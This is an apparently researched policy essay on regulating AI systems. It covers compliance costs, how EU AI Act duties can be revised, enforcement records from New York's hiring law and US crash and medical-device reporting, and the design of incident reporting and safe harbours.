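How verifiers are chosen and paid can greatly affect whether they report honestly. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned pollution auditors to some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. These auditors were paid from a central fund, and their work was randomly checked. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard than auditors under the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their own. The factories assigned to them also cut their pollution. An AI system's judgement is harder to measure than pollution,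 but regulators could copy the payment system directly. Letting each company choose its own verifier, as Clark and Hadfield suggest, would give up the random assignment.

### Cost to small firms

Estimates of what the AI Act will cost differ widely. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues put full compliance at about €29,300 for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. This included about €4,400 for documentation and record-keeping, €7,800 for human oversight and €10,700 for accuracy and robustness. A firm without a quality management system might need another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Commission's impact assessment gave only €6,000 to €7,000 for the supplier, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. All these figures are forecasts made before large language models became widespread.

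Most of these costs barely depend on the number of customers. A vendor with fifty customers could recover €29,300 by charging each about €590, whereas a clinic that commissioned its own system would pay the full amount. Sharing compliance work is therefore better than a general exemption, which would leave the clinic's patients unprotected. South Korea lets a business that has not materially modified an AI system adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection. The business must still handle human oversight and documentation itself.

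Some duties also burden firms less than they appear to, because firms want the result anyway. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, ran a 90-minute workshop with eight staff at an AI startup, who assessed 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act. The team lacked the required logging but also wanted it for tracing errors that customers reported, and it installed an open-source tool that served both compliance and error tracing. The startup already met other requirements, such as telling users that they were dealing with AI.

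Even so, seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time and money. The startup's products were not high-risk, it already held two management certifications, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer. A firm starting from nothing would probably find the work harder.

### Paperwork without safety

Staff at the same startup saw little value in technical documentation and formal risk management, which they thought served auditors more than users. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos warn that people who see a duty as box-ticking will carry it out that way. The fund's vendor, for example, could easily produce a hundred-page risk analysis that no engineer reads.

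Requiring companies to write plans can change how they behave. In a 2007 study, Bennear compared American factories in states with and without rules requiring pollution-prevention plans. The rules were associated with a fall of roughly 30% in toxic releases, although the effect faded after about six years. Managers who had to look for problems may have found cheap improvements, which eventually ran out. AI systems change faster than most factories, so repeated planning could remain useful for longer, but no comparable study of AI seems to exist.

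Regulators can reduce the risk of empty paperwork by testing the practices that documents describe. An inspector would learn more by spending a few days having the fund reconstruct fifty refusals than by reading its logging policy.

### A floor that becomes a ceiling

If the law requires six months of logs, vendors will probably make six months the default, and a fund that wants ten years may have to pay extra. Firms may also treat compliance as proof that they have done enough. This objection to legal minimums is strongest for exact numbers, such as China's 90% pass mark, because a provider can stop once it reaches them.

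Legislators can keep liability separate from minimum duties, so that companies still have a reason to do more than the minimum. In American law, meeting a safety statute doesn't normally prove that a company was careful, so a company that knew of a further danger can still lose in court. SB 813's proposed defence would have weakened that incentive. Regulators can also pair a numerical minimum with a broader duty, as the AI Act does for keeping logs. Even a low minimum helps patients whose insurer previously kept no logs.

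### Overlapping rules

An AI system can fall under several sets of duties at once. In South Korea, one system can exceed the compute threshold and also count as high-impact, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The invented fund has to comply with the AI Act, data protection law and national insurance law.

Most overlap between rules is duplication rather than conflict, and regulators can reduce it by accepting each other's evidence. When two US agencies wrote similar rules on chemical accidents, one to protect workers and the other to protect the public, they coordinated so that a firm could satisfy both with one management system. South Korea lets businesses reuse an EU fundamental rights impact assessment for its own similar assessment.

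When two rules contradict each other, regulators have to decide which one prevails. If a safety authority wants the fund to keep conversations for ten years and a data protection authority wants them deleted after one, sharing forms won't help. The two authorities would have to agree on a period for each type of record and publish it, so that following one authority's rule doesn't get the fund fined by the other.

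## How the duties are revised

Some of the log fields and retention periods that regulators agree on will prove wrong or go out of date. The European Commission must propose any change to the text of the AI Act, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on it. The Act also provides quicker routes, but none can change the wording of its logging duty.

### Ways to change a duty without a new statute

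| Route | AI Act provision | What it can change | Effect on logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Articles 7 and 97 | The list of high-risk uses and some technical rules | Mainly decides which systems must log |
| Revised standard | Article 40 | The method that gives a presumption of compliance | Can add fields in practice |
| Common specification | Article 41 | The same, but the Commission writes it | Can add fields in practice |
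| Guidelines | Article 96 | The Commission's published reading of the Act | Can recommend fields |
| Code of practice | Article 56 | How developers of general-purpose models show compliance | None for high-risk systems |
| Scheduled review | Article 112 | Nothing directly | May lead to a proposal for a new statute |

The Act sets no expiry date for the duties, and no measured event, such as a certain number of incidents, obliges the Commission to reconsider any of them.

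The European Commission can change or supplement non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts, using a power that legislators have given it. According to its *Article 97* page, this power lasts five years, is renewable, and can be revoked by the Parliament or the Council. Either can also block an individual act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time.

The list of delegated powers in the European Union's 2026 amending law does not include Article 12, which sets the logging duty. The Commission therefore can't add a field to the required logs, though it can extend the duty to other kinds of system. By August 2027 it must also specify where AI in regulated products may skip parts of Articles 9 to 15 because other product law gives equal protection. A delegated act could therefore relax logging for a medical device, but could not strengthen it.

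To add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must show that the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. This power has also been postponed and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page, starts in December 2027.

The fields in a vendor's logs will come mostly from standards, so a new edition of a standard is the most likely way to add a field. If a standard is late or inadequate, the European Commission can write a common specification instead, according to its *Article 41* page. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials told EU lawmakers the Commission had no current plans to do so.

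### What the first yearly review found

The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out a schedule of reviews. The Commission must check the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, consider by August 2028 whether Annex III needs new areas, and report on the whole Act by August 2029. Logging and human oversight therefore have no scheduled review of their own before 2029, although the Commission may propose amendments at any time.

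The first yearly review was due in 2025 and appeared on 20 May 2026 as the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission consulted member states, received 547 responses from the public and sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU law. About 30% needed closer study, and a third of those concerned areas on the high-risk list.

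The review found one potential gap in the bans, for systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It called for monitoring of several other uses, including AI companions, but judged most changes premature because the high-risk rules had not yet started. Legislators added a ban on these generation systems in the 2026 amendment, and it has applied since 2 December. The review had little influence on that addition, since Spain had proposed such a ban by February.

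The review took its incidents mostly from news reports, and the newest were a year old when it was published. It would have missed the invented fund's forty wrongful refusals unless a journalist had heard of them. Mandatory incident reports should give later reviews better evidence.

### How the high-risk rules came to start later

The high-risk rules for uses such as the fund's were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025 the standards weren't ready, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. After consulting on these problems, the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to tie the start date to its confirmation that standards and other support were available. Companies would then have six months to prepare for the uses in Annex III and twelve months for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, the rules would still start on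 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Several governments preferred fixed dates, according to comments the Council of the EU collected in February 2026. Germany argued that a flexible start would prolong uncertainty and that the proposal lacked criteria for judging whether the support was adequate. Estonia, Ireland, Denmark and Sweden also wanted fixed dates. Austria wanted to keep August 2026 and postpone only the penalties, so that authorities could give guidance and request corrections in the meantime.

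A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that legislators agreed on fixed dates in May 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. It was meant to give companies certainty, but it left them unsure for eight months whether they had to be ready by August.

The fixed dates match the latest dates in the Commission's proposal. Fixing the date probably made little difference for logging, because the two logging standards are due in May and June 2027, and six months' notice after the second would have ended in mid-December, later than the fixed date. Under either version, the duties would start even if the standards were delayed again.

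The best argument for the delay is that without standards, each vendor would have had to guess what Article 12 requires and might have had to rebuild its logs a year later. There were also no national authorities yet to answer questions. But Austria's plan would have dealt with much of this, since a company that guessed wrong would have received advice rather than a fine. It would also have given patients some protection sixteen months earlier. In that time, an assistant like the fund's, at 10,000 drafts a month, would produce 160,000 draft decisions.

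The delay also exempts more systems from the rules. A system in use before the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are further copies of the same model. A private recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. Its vendor would have a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make it safer. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and a similar deadline for private systems would have ended their exemption too.

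Legislators were stricter about marking AI-generated content. A draft gave existing systems until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks, but Austria, Belgium, Greece and Spain objected, partly because of deepfakes. The final law gave them four months, until 2 December 2026.

### Fast guidance and slow standards

The US federal guidance on control incidents appeared about three months after the Hugging Face breach. The European logging standard reached consultation only in spring 2026, as Smith reports, about three years after the Commission requested it.

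The American agencies saved time partly by issuing guidance without legal force. No company has to follow it, and following it gives no presumption of compliance with any law. The agencies also didn't have to hold a formal consultation or get national standards bodies to agree, and they left some of the harder questions, such as how to score severity, for later.

A slow process can still lack transparency. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates EU institutions, argued that this was true of the Commission's work on developing the AI Act's standards. The Commission had replied to an earlier request that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts belonged to.

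A regulator can use both routes, publishing guidance within weeks of a serious failure and then putting whatever works into the next edition of the standard, though the second step may never happen. The 2026 amendment moved toward voluntary guidance. It removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans and instead requires it to publish a voluntary one by September 2027. This gives vendors more flexibility but makes their plans harder to compare.

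### Planned adaptation

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that update old rules as knowledge improves. They use "planned adaptation" to mean both committing in advance to re-examine a rule and systematically gathering new evidence for that re-examination.

Only five of the 32 initiatives in the study qualified. The study could not confirm that six promised review cycles had ever taken place. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, while others gathered evidence but changed nothing. Staff at the highway safety agency, for example, knew of no case in which its studies of past rules had led to a revision.

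Aviation is one of the five. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, but the plane landed and no one died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended changes to the door, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets the rules, left the repair to a voluntary programme. In March 1974 a door with the same weakness failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

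The NTSB was then part of the Department of Transportation, like the FAA. A law that took effect in 1975 made it independent. The NTSB still can't change a rule, but the department must answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days. By 2010, according to McCray and colleagues, the NTSB had issued well over 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and the responsible authorities had adopted more than 80%. That adoption rate doesn't show how many accidents the changes prevented, and a cautious board could raise it by recommending only easy changes.

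All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. This makes it harder for an agency to ignore evidence that its own rule has failed. The AI Act has no comparable investigator for high-risk systems. Running one would also be harder, because a wrongful refusal, which may look like any other letter, is harder to notice than a plane crash.

Evidence can change what a regulator measures, as it did with air pollution. Under a law requiring reviews every five years, the US Environmental Protection Agency first limited all airborne particles, then those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles to more harm. The agency often missed the five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. A review date in a statute is much more useful if someone can go to court when the regulator misses it.

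### A revision cycle for one logging field

Suppose a health insurance supervisor oversees 40 insurers that use AI, including the invented fund, and wants to know whether their logs should record how much of each document reached the model. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Timing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Months 1–12 | The supervisor gathers 30 investigated failures from incident reports, appeals and challenge tests |
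| Look for repeated failures | Month 13 | In 11 of the 30, nobody could tell from the log whether the model had received the whole document |
| Propose a change | Month 14 | Logs must record pages received and pages passed to the model |
| Consult | Months 15–16 | Vendors point out that emails have no pages, so the rule counts characters for text files |
| Set a transition period | Months 17–28 | Twenty insurers, chosen at random, must comply after six months and the rest after twelve |
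| Measure the effect | Months 23–28 | The supervisor compares the two groups |

The staggered start makes the comparison fair. During the six months when only the first group has the field, the supervisor could send every insurer ten test claims in which the last pages of a letter go missing. If the first group notices the problem in 150 of its 200 tests and the second in only 60, the field is probably useful. Counting incident reports would be misleading, because a good field may increase the number of reports by exposing faults that nobody had noticed before.

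If the two groups do equally well, the supervisor should drop the field. The rule could make this more likely by having the field expire after three years unless the supervisor publishes evidence for keeping it. Expiry would be a poor choice for the logging duty as a whole, because the duty would lapse if the legislature were too busy to renew it.

The cycle takes more than two years, which is too long to leave a known fault uncorrected. The supervisor should therefore warn insurers in month 13 and recommend the field at once. It might be unable to make the field compulsory, because the AI Act limits what national authorities can add to its requirements. In that case, the supervisor could send its results to the standards committee for the next edition.

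Regulators can also widen a permission in stages. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes "adaptive licensing" of medicines, where a drug gets early approval for a limited group of patients. Regulators then follow those patients through registries and health records and adjust the licence as evidence arrives. The fund's assistant could similarly start with short letters and take on longer ones only after good results.

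### Measured triggers for a review

A regulator could also start a review when a measured event occurs, instead of waiting for a fixed date. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes this for robots in warehouses. One suggested trigger is a rise of more than 20% in robots' operating hours within a year, together with a fall of more than 10% in workers' hours on the affected tasks. Liu says these thresholds are illustrative and untested.

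For logging, the trigger might be a number of incidents in a year in which investigators lacked the same piece of information. Suppose one such incident a year is normal, and a new fault raises the average to four. If the incidents occur independently, the chances of starting a review in any one year are:

| Trigger | In a normal year | After the new fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| Two incidents | 26% | 91% |
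| Three incidents | 8% | 76% |

The lower threshold would trigger a needless review about once every four years, which is reasonable if a review takes a few weeks of staff time. It would be far too sensitive if crossing it changed the rule automatically, because two unrelated mistakes could then force every vendor to rebuild its logs.

Insurers could avoid either trigger by reporting less. Liu suggests audited data and outside verification for this kind of problem. The supervisor could also count failures found through its own tests and patients' appeals, which insurers can't easily suppress.

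### Stable rules and the risk of weakening them

McCray and colleagues give several reasons why agencies prefer not to revise rules. Companies may resist a rule that could soon disappear, revising a rule can make an agency look weak, and reviewing old rules uses money that agencies need for new ones. They also speculate that companies would rather have a poor rule than one that keeps changing and disrupts their plans.

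Companies have a good case against frequent changes to logging duties. A new field may require changes to every tool an agent uses, and it makes old and new logs harder to compare. Regulators can limit the disruption by making ordinary changes together, perhaps every two years, and issuing guidance on urgent faults in between. They can also leave the general duty alone and revise only the list of fields.

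A revision can also weaken duties. Besides changing dates, the 2026 amendment softened the duty to train staff and shortened the public register entry for systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons in that entry. Italy had objected that authorities needed the summary to decide which systems to check first. Authorities can still request any provider's full assessment, but they now have less information for choosing which ones to request. The amendment also strengthened the Act by adding the ban on sexual images and giving the AI Office more power.

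Requiring evidence before anyone removes a protection is a better safeguard than refusing to reopen rules, which would keep bad duties as well as good ones. Reviews can also strengthen rules. The American air quality reviews relaxed some limits and tightened others. The Commission can take a use off the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses a high risk and its removal would not lower the overall level of protection. That test does not bind legislators when they amend the Act itself. Before legislators delete a log field, a supervisor could at least publish the cases that investigators had solved with it.

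## Whether firms comply and what enforcement can do

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to uses like the invented fund's, so nobody can measure how many firms comply with them. Similar duties have applied elsewhere for years, and their record shows how firms respond and how often regulators notice a breach.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers in New York City that use certain software to screen applicants or decide promotions. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by race and sex, and they must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell applicants about the software.

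The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing its ratios, however low they are.

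For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. After checking what the students found, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had a report.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use qualifies, so two firms could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders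 can count the firms that comply but can't tell how many others should.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors said in a companion study that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. A published poor result could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, which are at most $1,500 per violation per day.

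A longer search, which took hundreds of hours, found more audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 found by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, which often includes automated scoring. Some employers had posted a new audit over the old one, so nobody could compare the two years. The data also lacked the race or sex of many applicants, which the paper showed could hide ratios below 0.8.

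### Why the city found so little

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

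The department had also chosen the companies poorly. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The check therefore missed any employer that had published nothing.

For everyone else, the department relied mainly on complaints. State auditors tested the city's hotline with calls about hiring software, and 75% of them never reached the department. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. So a low number of complaints was very weak evidence that employers were complying.

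The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them, citing limited resources. Its position may have changed. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more money and staff, a new data analysis division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. He can also subpoena records.

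The AI Act avoids part of New York's problem because providers must register high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those they consider exempt. From December 2027, public bodies such as the fund must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights and send the result to the market surveillance authority. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. An authority will have a list of systems to check, though the list won't include systems that firms hide entirely.

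### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required named companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers both self-driving vehicles and driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. Since June 2025, companies have had to report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly.

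The reports have exposed possible defects. In October 2024, for example, four crash reports led NHTSA to investigate how Tesla's driver assistance performed in fog, dust and sun glare. One of the crashes had killed a pedestrian.

Crash reports are much less useful for comparing companies because firms don't have to report how far their vehicles travel. A company with 60 crashes in 30 million miles would look worse than one with 20 crashes in 4 million, though its crash rate would be less than half as high. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating such counts as measures of relative safety. NHTSA also notes that firms whose vehicles transmit more data may report more crashes, so better monitoring can make a company look worse.

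Researchers have to clean the data before using them. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) reduced 2,295 reports on self-driving vehicles to 1,520 separate incidents. The insurers' research institute IIHS (2026) excluded a quarter of the unique records it examined, mostly for reasons such as a person driving at the time or the event not being a crash. It then set aside 78% of the rest as milder than crashes people normally report to the police. That left about one record in six for comparing self-driving vehicles with human drivers. The minor incidents may still help reveal defects, which was the order's original purpose.

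### Crashes the manufacturer didn't know about

Nobody knows how many reportable crashes go unreported. The clearest evidence comes from two fatal 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. According to Consumer Reports (2026), Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators called after a month.

Ford was already collecting data from the car in the first crash. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found that one of the company's programmes had recorded the trip until six seconds before impact. But Ford had designed the programmes to evaluate BlueCruise, and they did not transmit signs of a crash such as an airbag firing.

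NHTSA's deadline starts when a company receives notice of a crash, which gives companies a reason not to look for crashes. Consumer Reports wants the duty to cover any manufacturer that has the technical means to detect them. A manufacturer could respond by removing those means. The NTSB (2026) proposal is safer because it would require every new car with this kind of driver assistance to notify its maker automatically of a reportable crash. The equivalent for the invented fund would be a compulsory check for missing pages, rather than a duty to report any that someone happens to notice.

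Some companies know of a crash and still report it late. In August 2025, NHTSA began investigating Tesla after finding numerous reports filed several months or more after the crashes, although they were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash (Shepardson, 2025, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*). NHTSA found the delays by comparing two dates on Tesla's own forms.

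### Four decades of medical device reports

American manufacturers have had to report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices since 1984. Two years later, Congress's audit office estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals had no duty to report until Congress imposed one in 1990. This example supports placing duties on deployers of AI systems as well as providers.

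Late reports are still common. In a 2025 *BMJ* study of about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports, Everhart and colleagues found that about 71% arrived within the 30-day limit and 9% took more than six months. Many of the rest had missing or invalid dates. The reporting system has helped the FDA find dangerous devices, but after forty years the FDA still can't tell from it how often a device fails, because nobody has a full count of failures or uses.

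### How a regulator can find violations

| Method | Example at the invented fund | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document request | The authority asks for every log entry on 50 refusals | The fund may have kept poor records |
| Inspection | Officials watch handlers review drafts | Staff behave better while officials are present |
| Test account | An official poses as a patient and sends a fourteen-page letter | The official needs a convincing membership record |
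| Whistleblower | An engineer reports that the vendor deletes awkward entries | Few people will risk their job |
| Complaint | A patient disputes a refusal | Many patients won't know that AI was involved |
| Outside records | The authority compares hospital complaints with incident reports | It needs lawful access to both |

EU product safety law already lets market surveillance authorities inspect premises without notice and buy products under a false identity. Using test accounts would be a natural extension of these powers. Under the AI Act, the authorities can also read a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks prove insufficient. The Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025.

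An authority can use outside records to estimate how many incidents firms fail to report. Suppose insurers report 60 serious AI incidents in a year, and the authority separately finds 40 in hospital complaints and court files. If ten incidents appear on both lists, insurers reported a quarter of those the authority found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 240, and about 180 went unreported. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

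This kind of comparison exposed Cruise's omissions after the 2023 crash in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned from another agency that Cruise's car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise disputed that account but later admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA. It paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to resolve a criminal case. Losing its permits was far more costly, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

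The best evidence that inspections reduce harm comes from workplace safety. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces that officials had chosen at random for inspection with similar ones they hadn't chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. Inspections of AI firms could reduce harm to users by less, because missing records are harder to spot than physical hazards such as an unguarded saw.

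### Fines and orders under the AI Act

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or supplying a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most high-risk duties, including logging and oversight | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaking the duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower one applies to small companies except under the rules for general-purpose models. If the fund's vendor had an annual turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine for poor logging would be €1.2 million.

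The fund itself might pay no fine, because each EU country decides whether to fine public bodies. An order to stop using the assistant would be a greater threat, because the fund would immediately need dozens more case handlers.

The penalty for hiding an incident may also be lower than the table suggests. As adopted in 2024, the Act lists the high-risk duties that carry the €15 million maximum. The list includes the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not the provider's duty to report under Article 73. The penalty for a vendor that conceals a serious incident therefore depends largely on national law.

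National authorities enforce most high-risk duties, but the AI Office handles some cases itself. The Commission is drafting procedural rules for the AI Office's cases on AI systems. They cover a company's access to the evidence against it and how long the Commission has to act. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for stronger protection for outsiders who supply information. An engineer may stay silent if the accused company could identify them from the file.

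The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal and impose fines. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, after that year's incidents, are an early use of these powers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urge EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, including every step that can follow the Commission's questions, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The groups also point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. No formal decision or fine seems to have followed the Commission's questions by early December 2026.

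### Why firms hold back reports

A good incident report states what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these details help prevent the next incident but are just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company may also fear bad publicity that a less honest competitor would avoid. When the reporting threshold is unclear, its lawyers can easily conclude that an event doesn't need to be reported.

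Larger fines make hiding an incident more expensive, but if the authority rarely discovers hidden incidents, reporting one can still cost a company more if it leads to a lawsuit. GovAI therefore recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly.

### What aviation shows about safe harbours

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

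The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 partly as a result. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots were wary of confessing to the Federal Aviation Administration, their regulator. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

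The system has received more than two million reports, but NASA warns that they can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. Denmark provides better evidence that protecting people who report changes their behaviour. After a 2001 law gave its air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The increase suggests that controllers became more willing to report, but doesn't by itself show that there were fewer collisions.

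Companies may use protection for self-reporting differently from pilots. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) studied an American policy that reduced penalties for firms that disclosed their own environmental violations. The violations that firms disclosed were mostly minor compared with those that inspectors found, and often concerned paperwork. Pilots also risk their own lives when a flight is unsafe, whereas an AI vendor's managers are not physically at risk when their system wrongly refuses a patient treatment.

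A safe harbour for AI should therefore be narrow. It could reduce the fine for an accidental breach that a firm reports within the deadline, provided the firm preserves its logs and repairs the fault. It shouldn't cover concealment or known faults that the firm left unrepaired, and it shouldn't reduce what an injured patient can claim. Some firms would still stay silent for fear of lawsuits, but the alternative is to encourage reporting by limiting patients' compensation.

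### Secret reports and public accountability

New York's RAISE Act exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist or victim can't obtain them that way. California has a similar exemption, but the state must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 2027.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit, and engineers will probably write more frankly if they don't expect their words to be published. But secrecy also prevents the public from knowing whether the state acted on a warning, and it may keep other firms from learning of a fault they share.

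Summary reporting can spare regulators from handling large numbers of forms, as with the fund's quarterly counts of corrected drafts, but the regulator needs to publish the totals. For years the FDA let some medical device manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic summaries that it didn't publish. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunctions had gone into the unpublished summaries. A surgeon who checked the database would have badly underestimated the problem. The FDA ended the programme and released the old data in 2019.

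A public database can still omit the most useful part of a report, the written account of what happened. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for their accounts of crashes, and IIHS wants the agency to stop companies from redacting entire accounts. A better rule for AI would require publication of the type of failure, the harm, the three dates and the repair after a short delay. It could exempt personal data and exploitable details, with an independent official checking each confidentiality request.

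### Direct evidence for each duty

No study seems to have compared similar AI users with and without one of the four duties and found less harm among those under the duty. Escalation has the most direct support, because staff in Allegheny County caught some of a real system's errors. But reviewers missed many errors in several experiments, so the evidence supports well-designed review more than a general legal duty to provide it.

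Incident reporting has led to investigations of automated vehicles and medical devices, which is direct evidence that it can expose hazards. The evidence that it reduces harm comes largely from aviation, where many other safety measures improved at the same time. Challenge testing can find faults before release, but there is no evidence that New York's law, the closest example of a testing duty for deployed AI, has reduced discrimination, and null compliance makes its effect very hard to measure.

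The case for logging depends most on analogy. The United States began requiring electronic logs of truck drivers' hours in December 2017. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) found that drivers then broke the limits on working hours less often, but found no fall in crashes. Unsafe driving, such as speeding, increased, perhaps because drivers had less time to finish their routes. A logging duty for AI could improve whatever the authority checks in the log without reducing wrongful refusals.
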